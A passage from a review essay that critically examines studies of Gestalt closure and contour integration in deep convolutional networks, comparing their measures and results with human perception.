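A simpler possibility is that the closure in the shuffled-label network is left over from its random starting weights. The untrained network also had some closure, and the main analysis compares each of these two networks with the ordinary one and with zero, but not with each other. However, training on noise eliminated the initial closure, so closure does not survive every kind of training. Training on real photographs with meaningless labels at least preserved it, and may have strengthened it.

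Closure was clearly stronger with correct labels. The researchers take this to mean that real categories guide the network towards useful features. That is plausible, but a network that stores the shapes of objects would also benefit from correct labels, so this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A much smaller network gives better evidence about templates. It had three convolutional layers and was trained on only three categories, chosen at random from the thousand, but the four comparisons gave the same results. Training on three random categories is unlikely to lead a network to store a triangle. When the researchers trained either network on a single example per category, closure disappeared, so it requires some variety in the training images.

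They also compared small convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole image. Both kinds learned three categories equally well, but only the convolutional networks showed closure. Closure also depended on depth. In the small convolutional network, it appeared only in the last layer before the output, where each unit can respond to the whole image. In Inception, it appeared in all of the last eleven layers and was weakest in the shallowest of these.

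Kim and colleagues conclude that natural images, meaningful categories and a convolutional architecture are necessary and sufficient for closure. Their controls support a weaker claim about necessity, since networks still showed some closure either without training or without meaningful labels. They tested the role of architecture only in small networks, because they could not train a fully connected network to do well on all thousand categories.

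### Stored triangles and unfamiliar shapes

The closure measure by itself cannot distinguish a network that completes a triangle's outline from one that matches the visible parts to a stored template. Triangles are common in everyday objects such as roofs and road signs, so a network could have learned a template for them. It would then match aligned corners to the template better than disordered ones, and the match would improve as the visible edges got longer, which is the signature of closure. Kim and colleagues point out that their plain drawings look nothing like the training photographs, so the network cannot have memorised them, but a template need not be a copy of a whole photograph.

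Replacing the triangle with an unfamiliar figure would help, and Biscione and Bowers (2022) did this in a related test in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted experiments that James Pomerantz and colleagues published in 1977, in which people looked for the odd image among four. Adding the same lines to every image sometimes made the odd one much easier to find, for example when the lines turned a diagonal into a triangle. The added lines can't identify the odd image by themselves, so the advantage has to come from how they combine with the original figures.

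For a network, Biscione and Bowers measured the distance *D* between the activations for two images, before and after adding the lines:

CE = (D[with lines] − D[without lines]) / (D[with lines] + D[without lines])

CE stands for configural effect. If the distance grows from 4 to 6, CE is 2/10, or 0.2. A positive value means the added lines made the two images easier to tell apart.

Researchers tested 16 networks on 17 sets of figures. Among the five sets that had helped people most, three gave positive effects at the output of every network trained with labels. Two of these three contained triangles. The researchers then changed the added lines to produce an unfamiliar shape, and every network kept the effect except SimCLR, which was trained without labels and lost it in one of the two sets.

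This makes a triangle template less likely, at least for these figures. But the added lines closed the figure, so the networks may have responded to whether the shape was closed, as Biscione and Bowers suggest. A network can be sensitive to closed shapes without being able to complete a shape that has gaps.

The effects also differed from human grouping. Networks could distinguish some figures more easily with added lines that slow people down, and no network's pattern of effects across all 17 sets correlated significantly with the human pattern. Positive effects appeared almost only at the output layer. In the middle layers, the added lines usually made the images harder to tell apart. This order is odd because human grouping seems to come before recognition and help with it.

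Results with simple dots were closer to human ones. Adding a dot that created a difference in spacing or alignment made two images more distinct in every convolutional network trained with labels. The effect was larger for spacing than for alignment, as it is for people. But the effect was again absent from early layers and reversed in the middle ones.

Kim and colleagues had found closure well before Inception's output, and Biscione and Bowers also tested a version of Inception. Their results may differ because of the figures or the measure. When Biscione and Bowers used cosine similarity instead of distance, their effects became much weaker and some changed sign. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations, and part of the effect lay in that strength. Biscione and Bowers prefer distance because a network's calculations depend on how strong its activations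 are. That is a fair argument, but the result still depends on the choice of formula.

### Nine networks and four tests

In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) at KU Leuven in Belgium applied both measures to the same nine convolutional networks, which had already been trained to classify photographs and received no further training. They first repeated the triangle experiment with a larger canvas, because some of the disordered corners would have run over the edge of the original one.

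In five of the networks, closure rose clearly with the length of the visible edges, by more than 0.003 per pixel, or about 0.08 over the range from 3 to 29 pixels. AlexNet's slope was a tenth as steep. ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 showed no closure, although both are convolutional and had learned real categories from natural images. Convolution and this kind of training are therefore not sufficient for closure, at least by Kim and colleagues' measure.

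The Leuven group then replaced the corners with the notched discs of a Kanizsa triangle and again compared them with an outline triangle. Six networks had a detectable effect, but the steepest slope was about 0.001 per pixel. For the second measure, the group used squares, once with line fragments and once with notched discs. One pair of images contained two pieces of a square at opposite corners. The other pair had two more pieces added, which completed a square in only one image.

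In the table, the percentages give the largest share of each side that the researchers could remove before the effect disappeared.

| Network | Triangle fragments, cosine | Kanizsa triangles, cosine | Square fragments, distance | Kanizsa squares, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clear | Weak | 20% | 30% |
| DenseNet-121 | Weak | Weak | 40% | 40% |
| MobileNet V3 | None | Weak | 40% | 40% |
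| AlexNet | Weak | None | 40% | 30% |
| ResNet-50 | None | None | 50% | 40% |
| EfficientNet B0 | Clear | Weak | 40% | None |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Clear | Weak | 20% | None |
| Inception V3 | Clear | None | 30% | None |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | Clear | Weak | None | None |

Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed the effect in all four tests, and it was not always strong. For Kanizsa squares, VGG16's average CE never exceeded 0.034, compared with 0.321 for MobileNet V3. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the conclusion about the two networks but made clear that they were comparing the abilities of networks and people, not the underlying mechanisms.

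The disagreement between the measures is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the figure and the formula. ResNet-50 showed no closure effect for triangles with the cosine measure, but one of the largest for squares with the distance measure, with an average CE of up to 0.376. Running both formulas on both figures would show which change mattered. Without that comparison, a closure effect in one of these tests is weak evidence that the same network will show one in another.

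The Leuven group suggest that the results for Kanizsa figures may be weaker because convolutional networks are better at amodal completion than at illusory contours. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the discs may dilute any similarity to the triangle's outline because they take up much of the image and are unrelated to that outline. This dilution would occur even in a network that completed the contour perfectly well, so weaker results don't necessarily mean weaker illusory contours.

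The group also found that networks with low scores for resembling the brain's first visual area were less likely to show the effect with the distance measure. However, eight of the nine networks scored between 0.446 and 0.538, while SqueezeNet scored 0.158, so the relation probably depends a lot on that one network.

### Polygons with gaps

The same group also tested the networks' answers. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of each network with one that had an output for each of ten kinds of polygon, from triangles to twelve-sided figures. They trained this layer on 320 complete polygons. Then they removed the middle of every side, in steps of 10%, and measured how often the networks still named the polygon correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

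With complete outlines, accuracy was around 90% for VGG16 and SqueezeNet but only 40 to 50% for EfficientNet and MobileNet, even though the researchers had trained the networks on these images. Accuracy dropped sharply in all the networks as soon as 10% of each side was missing, but it stayed well above chance until 20 to 30% was missing. The researchers conclude that the networks did not show closure in this test and may depend heavily on local features.

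A network that fills in small gaps should perform almost as well on broken outlines as on whole ones, so the sharp drop is evidence against completion. But the drop may also come from the last layer, which was trained on outlines without line ends. A gap in each side adds six line ends to a triangle and 24 to a twelve-sided figure. These could disrupt that layer's output even if an earlier layer had joined the pieces. The researchers could check this by also training the last layer on broken outlines, then testing it on broken outlines whose pieces are slightly misaligned. If it performed equally well on aligned and misaligned pieces, it would not be using alignment.

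The task also tests more than completion, because most people would have to count to tell eleven sides from twelve, with or without gaps.

### Shapes behind a cover

Kim and colleagues treat a broken triangle as a shape behind an invisible cover. A visible cover gives a network more information, but correct recognition is then even weaker evidence of completion, since the network may recognize the shape from the visible part alone. Psychologists avoid this problem by asking people to search for a shape and inferring from the search time what it looks like to them.

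Rensink and Enns (1998), in *Early completion of occluded objects*, found that people are slow to find a normally conspicuous fragment if its completed shape resembles the other items on display. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* describes one version of the task, in which people look for a notched circle among whole ones. They find it at once when it stands alone, but if another shape seems to cover the notch, they see one more whole circle and struggle to find the target. Completing the circle makes them worse at the task, so they are evidently not doing it as a deliberate strategy.

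Cherian and Arun (2024), in *What do we see behind an occluder?*, used search times to find out what people see behind a cover, and made the same comparison for networks. They drew pairs of shapes whose contours were identical up to where the cover began, then swapped the hidden parts. This gave each covered shape two possible completions, one consistent with the rest of the shape and one inconsistent. People searched for the one different shape among identical ones, which takes longer the more alike the two shapes look.

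The method compares patterns of search times. In an invented example with three covered shapes, people need 0.8 seconds to find A among Bs, 1.6 to find A among Cs and 1.2 to find B among Cs. The same searches take 0.7, 1.5 and 1.1 seconds when the shapes have consistent completions, and 1.4, 0.9 and 1.2 when they have inconsistent ones. The times for the covered shapes follow the consistent pattern, so the covered shapes look to people like the consistent versions. For a network, researchers can use distances between activations instead of search times.

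The preprint of *What do we see behind an occluder?* describes two experiments. One used shapes with curved or straight corners, and the other used shapes with irregular or symmetric features. In both, people's search times for covered shapes matched the consistent completions better. Networks trained to recognise objects gave a similar result for curved and straight corners, but not for irregular and symmetric features. Cherian and Arun conclude that networks seem to extend simple contours behind a cover but not more complex ones.

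The local-cue account can explain this result at least as well. A network that represented only the visible corners would represent a covered shape with curved corners similarly to a shape with curved corners everywhere. An inconsistent completion adds straight corners, which makes the match worse, so the network would appear to have extended the contour. It would also fail in the second experiment, as the tested networks did, because symmetry is a relation between distant parts that no single corner reveals. Local cues could also explain people's results in the first experiment, but not in the second.

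Even deciding which object is in front may require mostly local information. Where one object's edge disappears behind another's, the two edges usually form a T, and the top of the T belongs to the object in front. Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained several convolutional networks to decide which of two overlapping rectangles owned a border, and then removed parts of the contours. The networks could still do the task, but their accuracy depended strongly on whether junctions remained visible. Accuracy also rose roughly in proportion to how much of the surrounding border was left, so the networks did not use isolated edges alone. But a network can decide which rectangle owns a border near a T-junction without completing either rectangle.

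*Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes a more direct comparison with human search. It uses four tasks that psychologists use to study amodal completion to test a visual-search model built on VGG16. Neither a standard version trained on photographs nor a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer, which feeds its output back into itself, completed the covered objects automatically.

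The negative result is informative because VGG16 was one of the two networks that showed closure in all four of the Leuven group's tests. Kim and colleagues had noted that similar activations are necessary but not sufficient for behaviour that reflects closure, because something must also use the similarity. In the search model, the similarity may have been too small to affect the search, or the visible cover may have changed VGG16's activations more than the gaps in a line drawing do. Measuring closure inside the search model, on its own test images, would distinguish these possibilities.

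## Contours hidden among random line elements: probes and saliency maps

A network could have stored triangles from photographs of roofs and road signs, but not a path that a computer draws at random for each image. Field, Hayes and Hess used such paths in a task nicknamed "snake in the grass", hiding them among randomly oriented elements to study good continuation in people.

*Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic, 2025) reviews what researchers have since found with it. People find a snake harder to detect if its elements lie across the path like the rungs of a ladder, and do little better than chance if the elements are slanted relative to the path. Straight snakes are the easiest to find, and detection gets worse as the path curves more or changes direction.

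Field, Hayes and Hess explained their results with an "association field", a region around each element within which the visual system links it to similar and suitably aligned neighbours. Many researchers attribute this linking to sideways connections between cells in the early visual cortex or to feedback from later areas. A system that passes information only forwards seemed unable to do the task, because there are too many possible paths for it to have a detector for each.

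Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested this assumption in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* using AlexNet, which has no sideways or feedback connections. They expected it to fail.

### The display

Each image was 512 pixels square and contained 256 small striped patches, one in each cell of a 16-by-16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches formed a path. A program started the path 64 pixels from the centre of the image, heading towards the centre but turned to one side by an angle β. It took twelve steps of about 32 pixels, turning left or right by β before each one, with up to 10° of random variation. In the middle of each step it placed a patch that pointed along the path. The path is nearly straight when β is small and wiggles or curls when β is large.

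Each image with a contour was paired with one without. Both images had the same 244 background patches, and their other 12 patches were in the same places, but in the image without a contour those 12 pointed in random directions. The positions and spacing of the patches therefore can't be used to tell whether a contour is present.

A network is unlikely to find the random paths by matching templates of whole shapes. Each path has eleven turns after the first step, so for any β above zero there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of left and right turns, before counting the random variation and the different starting points. The main training set had only 416 paths for each of six values of β, so a network that stored them would rarely see one again. Unlike everyday objects drawn in fragments, the paths also belong to no familiar category. A network could still store short pieces, such as three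 patches in a gentle arc, but if it applied such a piece at any position and tilt, it would in effect be using the rule of good continuation.

### What the layers contain and what they can learn

Doshi and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of AlexNet's 21 layers to distinguish images with a contour from images without one. They tested each probe on 600 new images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

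Probe accuracy did not exceed 60% in any layer when AlexNet had random weights. After the network had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, accuracy peaked at 68%, in the deeper layers. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, starting from the ImageNet weights and training all of its layers on the contour task along with the probe. This raised accuracy above 90% in the deeper layers, with a peak of 94.3%.

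The 68% measures the information that a linear probe can read from the network after it has learned only from photographs. The gain over random weights is modest but larger than the margin of error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for 600 images. The 94.3% measures what the network can be taught with about 5,000 contour images, because fine-tuning changes the layers that the probe reads. It shows that the architecture can do the task without feedback, but not that AlexNet was joining contours when it classified photographs, and Doshi and colleagues don't claim that it was. Training the same architecture from random weights on the contour images would show how much the photographs contributed to the final score.

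Newer networks did no better without fine-tuning. Probes reached about 69% on ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, and only 58% on a vision transformer, even though the transformer's attention heads can link distant parts of an image directly. The probes read only the class token, a list of numbers that the transformer uses for its final answer. Information about the contour may have been present in the lists for individual patches but never reached the class token, because naming objects did not require it.

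Doshi and colleagues found a similar gap between what a network can already do and what it can be taught in another grouping task. People find it harder to judge the offset between two short vertical lines when a shape surrounds them, but easier again when more copies of the shape are added alongside, presumably because the shapes then form their own group. VGG19 with its ImageNet weights frozen fell to chance when one shape surrounded the lines. After fine-tuning on images that kept the lines and shapes apart, the network could reproduce the human pattern, but only about two of eight training runs did so clearly. One successful run is enough to prove that an architecture has a capacity, but many runs are needed to measure how reliably training produces it.

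### Guided backpropagation

High accuracy does not show which parts of the image a network uses, so Doshi and colleagues made saliency maps with guided backpropagation. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014).

Ordinary backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each unit would change the output. This quantity is the unit's gradient. AlexNet's units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so a small change to a negative input has no effect and its gradient is zero. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient that arrives from the layer above:

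g(below) = g(above) if the unit's input and g(above) are both positive, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three units have inputs of 2, 1 and −1, and the gradients arriving from above are 3, −4 and 5. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 3, −4 and 0, but guided backpropagation passes on 3, 0 and 0, which removes all trace of the second unit, the one that was lowering the output. This makes the maps much cleaner, but as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the result is no longer a true gradient. In a contour map, evidence against a contour disappears at each step.

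The researchers compared two fine-tuned networks. One had its probe attached after the second convolutional layer. It scored 59.6%, and its saliency map showed little or no concentration along the contour. The other had its probe after the last convolutional stage. It scored 91.5%, and its map was concentrated on the patches of the contour.

They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen contour pixel has a higher saliency than a randomly chosen background pixel. If two contour pixels have saliencies of 5 and 3 and two background pixels have 4 and 1, the contour pixel is higher in three of the four pairings, so the score is 0.75. A map unrelated to the contour would score about 0.5.

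Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether guided backpropagation and other saliency methods depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the maps at each stage. Ordinary gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this is because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of how the network classifies it.

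*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the randomisation test proves. Guided and ordinary backpropagation did equally well on tasks designed for a modified version of the test, so a method's failure on the original test may depend partly on the task.

The criticism is less damaging for contour displays than for photographs. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, which looks like an explanation of the answer "bird". In the contour display, all 256 patches have the same stripes, so an edge detector would respond as strongly to the background as to the contour, and edge detection alone does not explain why the contour stood out. Repeating the measurement after randomising the fine-tuned network's weights would still be worthwhile.

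### Testing for alignment

Saliency on the contour's patches could reflect their positions rather than their alignment, because the program placed them by a different rule from the background patches. Doshi and colleagues therefore compared each image with a version that had randomly oriented patches in the same 12 positions. The network was more sensitive to the patches when they were aligned, and this difference was larger in networks with the probe attached to a deeper layer. The comparison does not rely on people judging the maps by eye, but its numbers still come from guided backpropagation.

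In their other check, done without a saliency map, the researchers shifted each patch of the contour at right angles to the path by up to 8 pixels and measured the network's accuracy. The patches are about 16 pixels across. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew and was close to chance at 8 pixels.

The shift barely changes the distances between patches and leaves their orientations unchanged. If two neighbours on a straight stretch, 32 pixels apart, move 8 pixels in opposite directions, they end up about 36 pixels apart and still parallel. But the line joining them turns by about 27°, so neither patch points at the other any more. They are no longer relatable by Kellman and Shipley's rule, because a curve between them would have to bend one way and then back. A network that relied only on nearby patches having similar orientations should have performed much better on the shifted patches.

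The result also suggests that the network did not rely on either of two simpler cues that the display may contain. First, every path starts roughly towards the centre of the image, so its first patches may point at the centre more often than random patches do. Second, a nearly straight path adds a dozen similar orientations to the image, which a network could detect by counting orientations and ignoring position. A sideways shift of 8 pixels barely alters the first cue for most patches and leaves the second intact, but it destroyed the network's performance. This is the strongest evidence in the study that AlexNet had learned a relation between the positions and orientations of edges rather than a local cue.

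### How much of the path a unit can see

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In AlexNet, receptive fields grow from layer to layer and are 195 pixels wide in the fifth and last convolutional layer. To test whether contour detection depends on this growth, Doshi and colleagues built four "PinholeNets", which have as many layers and filters as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. They trained these networks on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on contours with the probe attached to the fifth layer.

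| Network | Receptive field in the fifth layer | Accuracy on photographs (1,000 categories) | Accuracy on contours (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half the usual training | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | About 56% | 88.8% |

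The PinholeNets recognised photographs nearly as well as AlexNet but were far worse at finding contours. It is unlikely that they failed because they had learned less from ImageNet, since the half-trained AlexNet recognised photographs less well than P31 and P33 but detected contours as well as the fully trained network. *Feedforward Neural Networks can capture Human-like Perceptual and Behavioral Signatures* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that BagNets, which are also restricted to small regions, could not learn the task under any of the training regimes tried.

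Every unit in the second fully connected layer receives input from the whole image, but with the probe attached there, P11 and P17 still detected contours poorly. P31 and P33 did better, and AlexNet did best. The researchers conclude that contour detection depends on a gradual increase in receptive field size. This seems broadly right, but the PinholeNets also lack the pooling steps that AlexNet has between layers. They also differ from one another in filter size and spacing, which may explain why P33 is 9 points better than P31, since 2 extra pixels of receptive field hardly seem enough.

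The table also helps show whether the network joins the patches into one contour or merely adds up local signs of alignment, which the sideways shift leaves open. A few neighbouring patches in any random field line up by accident. A contour adds eleven more aligned pairs, so a network could do fairly well by counting aligned pairs without linking one to the next. A linear probe on P33's fifth layer can do little more than this, because each unit covers parts of two neighbouring patches at most and the probe can only add up the units' outputs. Its 70.7% is therefore a rough estimate of what counting pairs can achieve, and AlexNet's 88.8% suggests that AlexNet uses longer stretches of the contour.

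But the receptive fields of AlexNet's units in that layer are too small to cover a long contour. They span about six steps of the path, while a straight path is over 350 pixels long. The probe could reach its score by adding up evidence from overlapping stretches of about six patches. Doshi and colleagues propose that the top of the hierarchy represents the "integrated whole". Units in the fully connected layers could do so, but the accuracy figures don't show that they do.

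### Earlier networks built to trace contours

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, used a task that is harder to solve by counting. Their Pathfinder images contain two long dashed paths, several short ones and two white circles. The network has to classify whether the circles are at the two ends of one path or at the ends of different paths. Because both kinds of image contain two long paths, the amount of alignment does not distinguish them, and the network has to work out which dashes belong together.

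As in the contour display, the number of possible path shapes grows exponentially with length. Linsley and colleagues used paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, with a million images for each length. In their recurrent network, the hGRU, units in a single layer exchange signals with their neighbours over several steps. With eight steps it solved all three lengths almost perfectly. The 14-dash paths needed all eight steps, while the 9-dash paths needed six and the 6-dash paths four. This suggests that the network spreads a signal along the path. People also take longer to trace a curve when its ends are further apart.

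Feedforward networks with one layer in place of the hGRU solved only the shortest paths and were at chance on the others. Three-layer versions solved 9-dash paths unless their filters were small. Of the five-layer versions, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving 14-dash paths. ResNet-152 also solved the longest paths, but with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU. The shallower 18- and 50-layer ResNets did not solve them.

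Linsley and colleagues had already found that some feedforward networks can follow long contours if they are deep enough, though they considered this a brute-force solution. Doshi and colleagues' result is consistent with theirs, since both studies found that success depends on how far information can travel across the image before the network produces its output. Information can travel further through depth and growing receptive fields, or through repeated exchange between neighbouring units.

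The connections that the hGRU learned also follow a geometric regularity, which bears on what kind of rule it used. After training on Pathfinder, units excited neighbours that lay on the same line and inhibited those at right angles, much like an association field. When Linsley and colleagues trained the network to detect contours in photographs instead, the pattern was more regular.

### The match with people

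If AlexNet has learned something like human good continuation, the contours that are hard for people should also be hard for it. Doshi and colleagues divided 1,000 pairs of images among human participants, with β set to 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. Participants saw each image for half a second and reported which one contained a contour. The researchers rotated the two images differently so that nobody could find the answer by spotting what had changed. Of 108 participants, they kept the 78 whose overall accuracy and pattern of results were close to the group's, though including everyone made almost no difference to the results.

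People were accurate with gentle curves and got steadily worse as β increased. Some image pairs were also consistently harder than others with the same β. The researchers split the participants into two halves, whose scores for individual pairs correlated at 0.65. Correcting for the smaller size of the halves gives 2 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.65), or about 0.79, which is roughly the best correlation any model could be expected to reach.

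For the network, they used the difference between its "contour present" outputs for the two images in each pair. The network fine-tuned on the full range of curvatures correlated with people at only 0.19. It detected the most strongly curved paths better than people did, and its accuracy did not fall with curvature as theirs did. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 copies, each on a single value of β, from 0° to 30° in steps of 2°. The copy trained on 20° correlated with people at 0.77, close to the ceiling, and its accuracy fell with curvature much as people's did. In the 2023 version of the study, which had 46 people, the best match was at 18°, with a correlation of about 0.70.

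Part of the 0.77 correlation must come from the shared decline in performance as curvature increases. Any network that does better on gentle curves than on tight ones will correlate positively with people across the whole set. A stronger test would be to calculate the correlation separately for each value of β, which would show whether the network also predicts which of two equally curved paths people find harder to see.

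The network trained on 20° paths gives further evidence against memorised paths. Two paths with the same sequence of turns but a different β soon diverge. After five turns in the same direction, a 20° path has changed its heading by 100° and a 45° path by 225°, so a stored 20° path would match most of the test images poorly. A rule about neighbouring patches would still apply when the turns are somewhat larger, and its accuracy should fall gradually, as the network's did. Because of the random variation, the network's training paths contained turns of 10° to 30°, which overlap with the turns in the 15° and 30° test paths. The test paths at 45° and above lie outside that range, and there too the network's accuracy declined much as people's did.

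Fine-tuning on tighter curves instead gave correlations with people of only 0.2 at 45°, −0.49 at 60° and −0.63 at 75°. A negative correlation means that the network tended to do best on the paths people found hardest. AlexNet can evidently learn relations between edges that people are poor at using, so its architecture does not by itself impose human good continuation. Doshi and colleagues note that neighbouring edges on natural contours often differ in orientation by about 20°, and suggest that human vision is tuned to this. This is plausible, but their networks learned the preference for gradual curves from artificial displays, and training on photographs alone had not taught AlexNet to detect the contours well at any curvature.

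### Learning to join elements from photographs alone

A different kind of training on photographs may be enough for a network to join contours. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to remove noise from images, as diffusion image generators do. One of these networks had been trained on natural images and never on a contour task. When given a display in which some of the striped patches formed a horizontal and a vertical line, it produced an image that joined those patches into continuous contours.

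To find out how, they built a much simpler model with nearly the same performance. It describes an image *x* as a sum of small picture elements with strengths *z*, and looks for the strengths that minimise

E = |x − Φz|² / 2σ² + γ · (Σ λᵢ|zᵢ| + ½ Σ Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Φz is the picture the elements add up to, σ is the amount of noise, and γ is the weight on the bracket. The first term keeps the picture close to the input, and the λ term keeps most elements switched off. M contains a number for every pair of elements. If M is −0.4 for two elements that are both active at strength 1, the bracket falls by 0.4, which favours using them together.

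When the model was trained on natural scenes, its elements became short oriented edges, and M came to favour pairs that lie along a common line. Yun and colleagues also trained a version with M fixed at zero, which produced spurious edges in noisy regions because it processed each edge in isolation. M's preference for aligned pairs is unusually direct evidence for a geometric regularity, since one can read the learned relation between edges from the model's weights. However, the evidence that the model completes contours is mostly example images, and the sideways shift that Doshi and colleagues used would be a good test of whether it does.

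The same model also learned something closer to a template when its training images were all faces. More than 30% of its elements then became "detached", meaning they drew nothing in the picture and acted only through M. With these elements, the changes that were likely under the model were coordinated across the face, such as moving both eyes together. When the researchers removed the detached elements' interactions, the likely changes still followed the contours in the image but no longer kept the face consistent as a whole.

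## Everyday objects drawn in fragments: a comparison of 1,038 models

A network that can find a path among random lines doesn't necessarily use that ability to recognise objects, because it may instead rely on having learned what a boot or a banana looks like. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition directly by having 50 people and 1,038 networks name everyday objects drawn as scattered fragments of outline.

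The researchers started from photographs of 48 objects, four from each of 12 categories such as truck, hat, pan, banana and sewing machine. Software located each object's contours and placed small elements along them. One set of drawings used short segments aligned with the contour, and the other used dots, which mark a position on the contour but not its direction. Each set had nine densities, ranging from as many elements as would fit without overlap, labelled 100%, down to 12% of that number.

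Each person saw drawings made of either segments or dots. A drawing appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and the person chose one of the 12 categories. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. These participants began with the sparsest drawings and worked up to full contours and colour photographs, so they saw the same objects many times. Ten more people who skipped the sparser drawings did equally well on the densest ones, so practice probably does not explain the results.

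### Two ways to read out an answer

The researchers could test 621 of the networks "zero-shot", meaning without further training. These networks already sorted images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to match those categories to the 12 in the experiment.

The researchers also trained a linear decoder, or linear probe, on the layer before the output in all 1,038 models. The decoder calculates a score for each of the 12 categories and picks the highest. For each density, they fitted it on 120 new fragmented drawings, ten per category, made from ImageNet photographs.

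A network can fail the zero-shot test simply because white fragments on a black background look nothing like its training photographs. The decoder partly corrects for this, but it is trained on labelled fragments, and people had no such practice. It also resembles a template matcher, since it stores one list of weights per category and compares every image with all 12 lists. As with any linear probe, high accuracy does not show that the network joined the fragments.

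### Accuracy and the number of fragments

People reached 50% accuracy with only 35% of the fragments. Their accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of elements. With *x* as the percentage of elements shown, Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted these lines to the results for people and for 528 publicly available networks:

people: accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51
networks with a decoder: accuracy = 0.09 ln(x) + 0.03
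networks, zero-shot: accuracy = 0.04 ln(x) − 0.03

The table gives the accuracies that these lines predict.

| | 12% of elements | 35% of elements | 100% of elements | Gain from doubling the elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% | 20 points |
| Networks with a decoder | 25% | 35% | 44% | 6 points |
| Networks, zero-shot | 7% | 11% | 15% | 3 points |

Most networks were close to chance in the zero-shot test. With a decoder, they matched people on the sparsest drawings, which people saw without any practice, but the gap in people's favor grew as more of each drawing was shown. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that even with a decoder, the networks were barely above chance when 35% of the elements were shown. This description seems too harsh, because their fitted line gives about 35% accuracy at that point, four times the chance level.

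*Current DNNs are Unable to Integrate Visual Information Across Object Discontinuities* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested 14 networks zero-shot. The networks averaged 90% on the colour photographs but only 51% on complete contours, which people named almost perfectly. A good part of the loss therefore came from removing colour and texture, before the contours had any gaps.

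GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, was the exception among the zero-shot models. It received the same instructions as the human participants, and its accuracy was almost the same as theirs.

### Training data

A network's accuracy correlated more strongly with the size of its training set (0.814) than with the amount of computation it used per image (0.334). The type of architecture mattered little. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, convolutional networks scored 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%. Only networks trained on billions of images came near human accuracy. Averaged over all conditions, including the intact images, the best network with a decoder scored 55% and the average person 59%.

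A correlation of 0.814 means training-set size accounts for about two thirds of the variation (0.814² = 0.66). That figure depends on which networks are in the sample. The researchers trained about half of them, mostly on small sets, the smallest with about 500 images. A network trained on 500 images will fail at almost any recognition task, and including many such networks raises the correlation.

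Large training sets also differ from small ones in content. Most of the billion-image sets in the study come from the web and probably contain far more drawings, logos and clip art than ImageNet. Many also include captions, which provide a different training signal from category labels. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of the number of images from the effects of what they depict and the text that accompanies them.

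### The integration bias

To find out whether the better networks were joining contours, Lonnqvist and colleagues defined an integration bias:

integration bias = accuracy on segments − accuracy on dots

Suppose a network names 24 of the 48 objects correctly from segments and 18 from dots. Its accuracies are 50% and 37.5%, so its integration bias is 12.5 percentage points. A weaker network that correctly names 7 from segments and 5 from dots has a bias of about 4 points.

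People recognized objects much better from segments than from dots. Networks did too on average, but by a smaller margin. This bias toward segments grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.594), and networks with a larger bias were more accurate overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks learn contour integration from data and do not need sideways connections for it.

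Part of the link between bias and accuracy is built into the measure. In the example, guessing alone would give about 4 correct answers out of 48. Above that level, the weaker network has 3 correct answers from segments and 1 from dots, and the stronger network has 20 and 14. Relative to its overall ability, the weaker network gains more from orientation. Its bias is small because its accuracy is low. More generally, if S and D are a network's accuracies on segments and dots, then across a set of networks

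cov(S − D, (S + D)/2) = (var S − var D)/2

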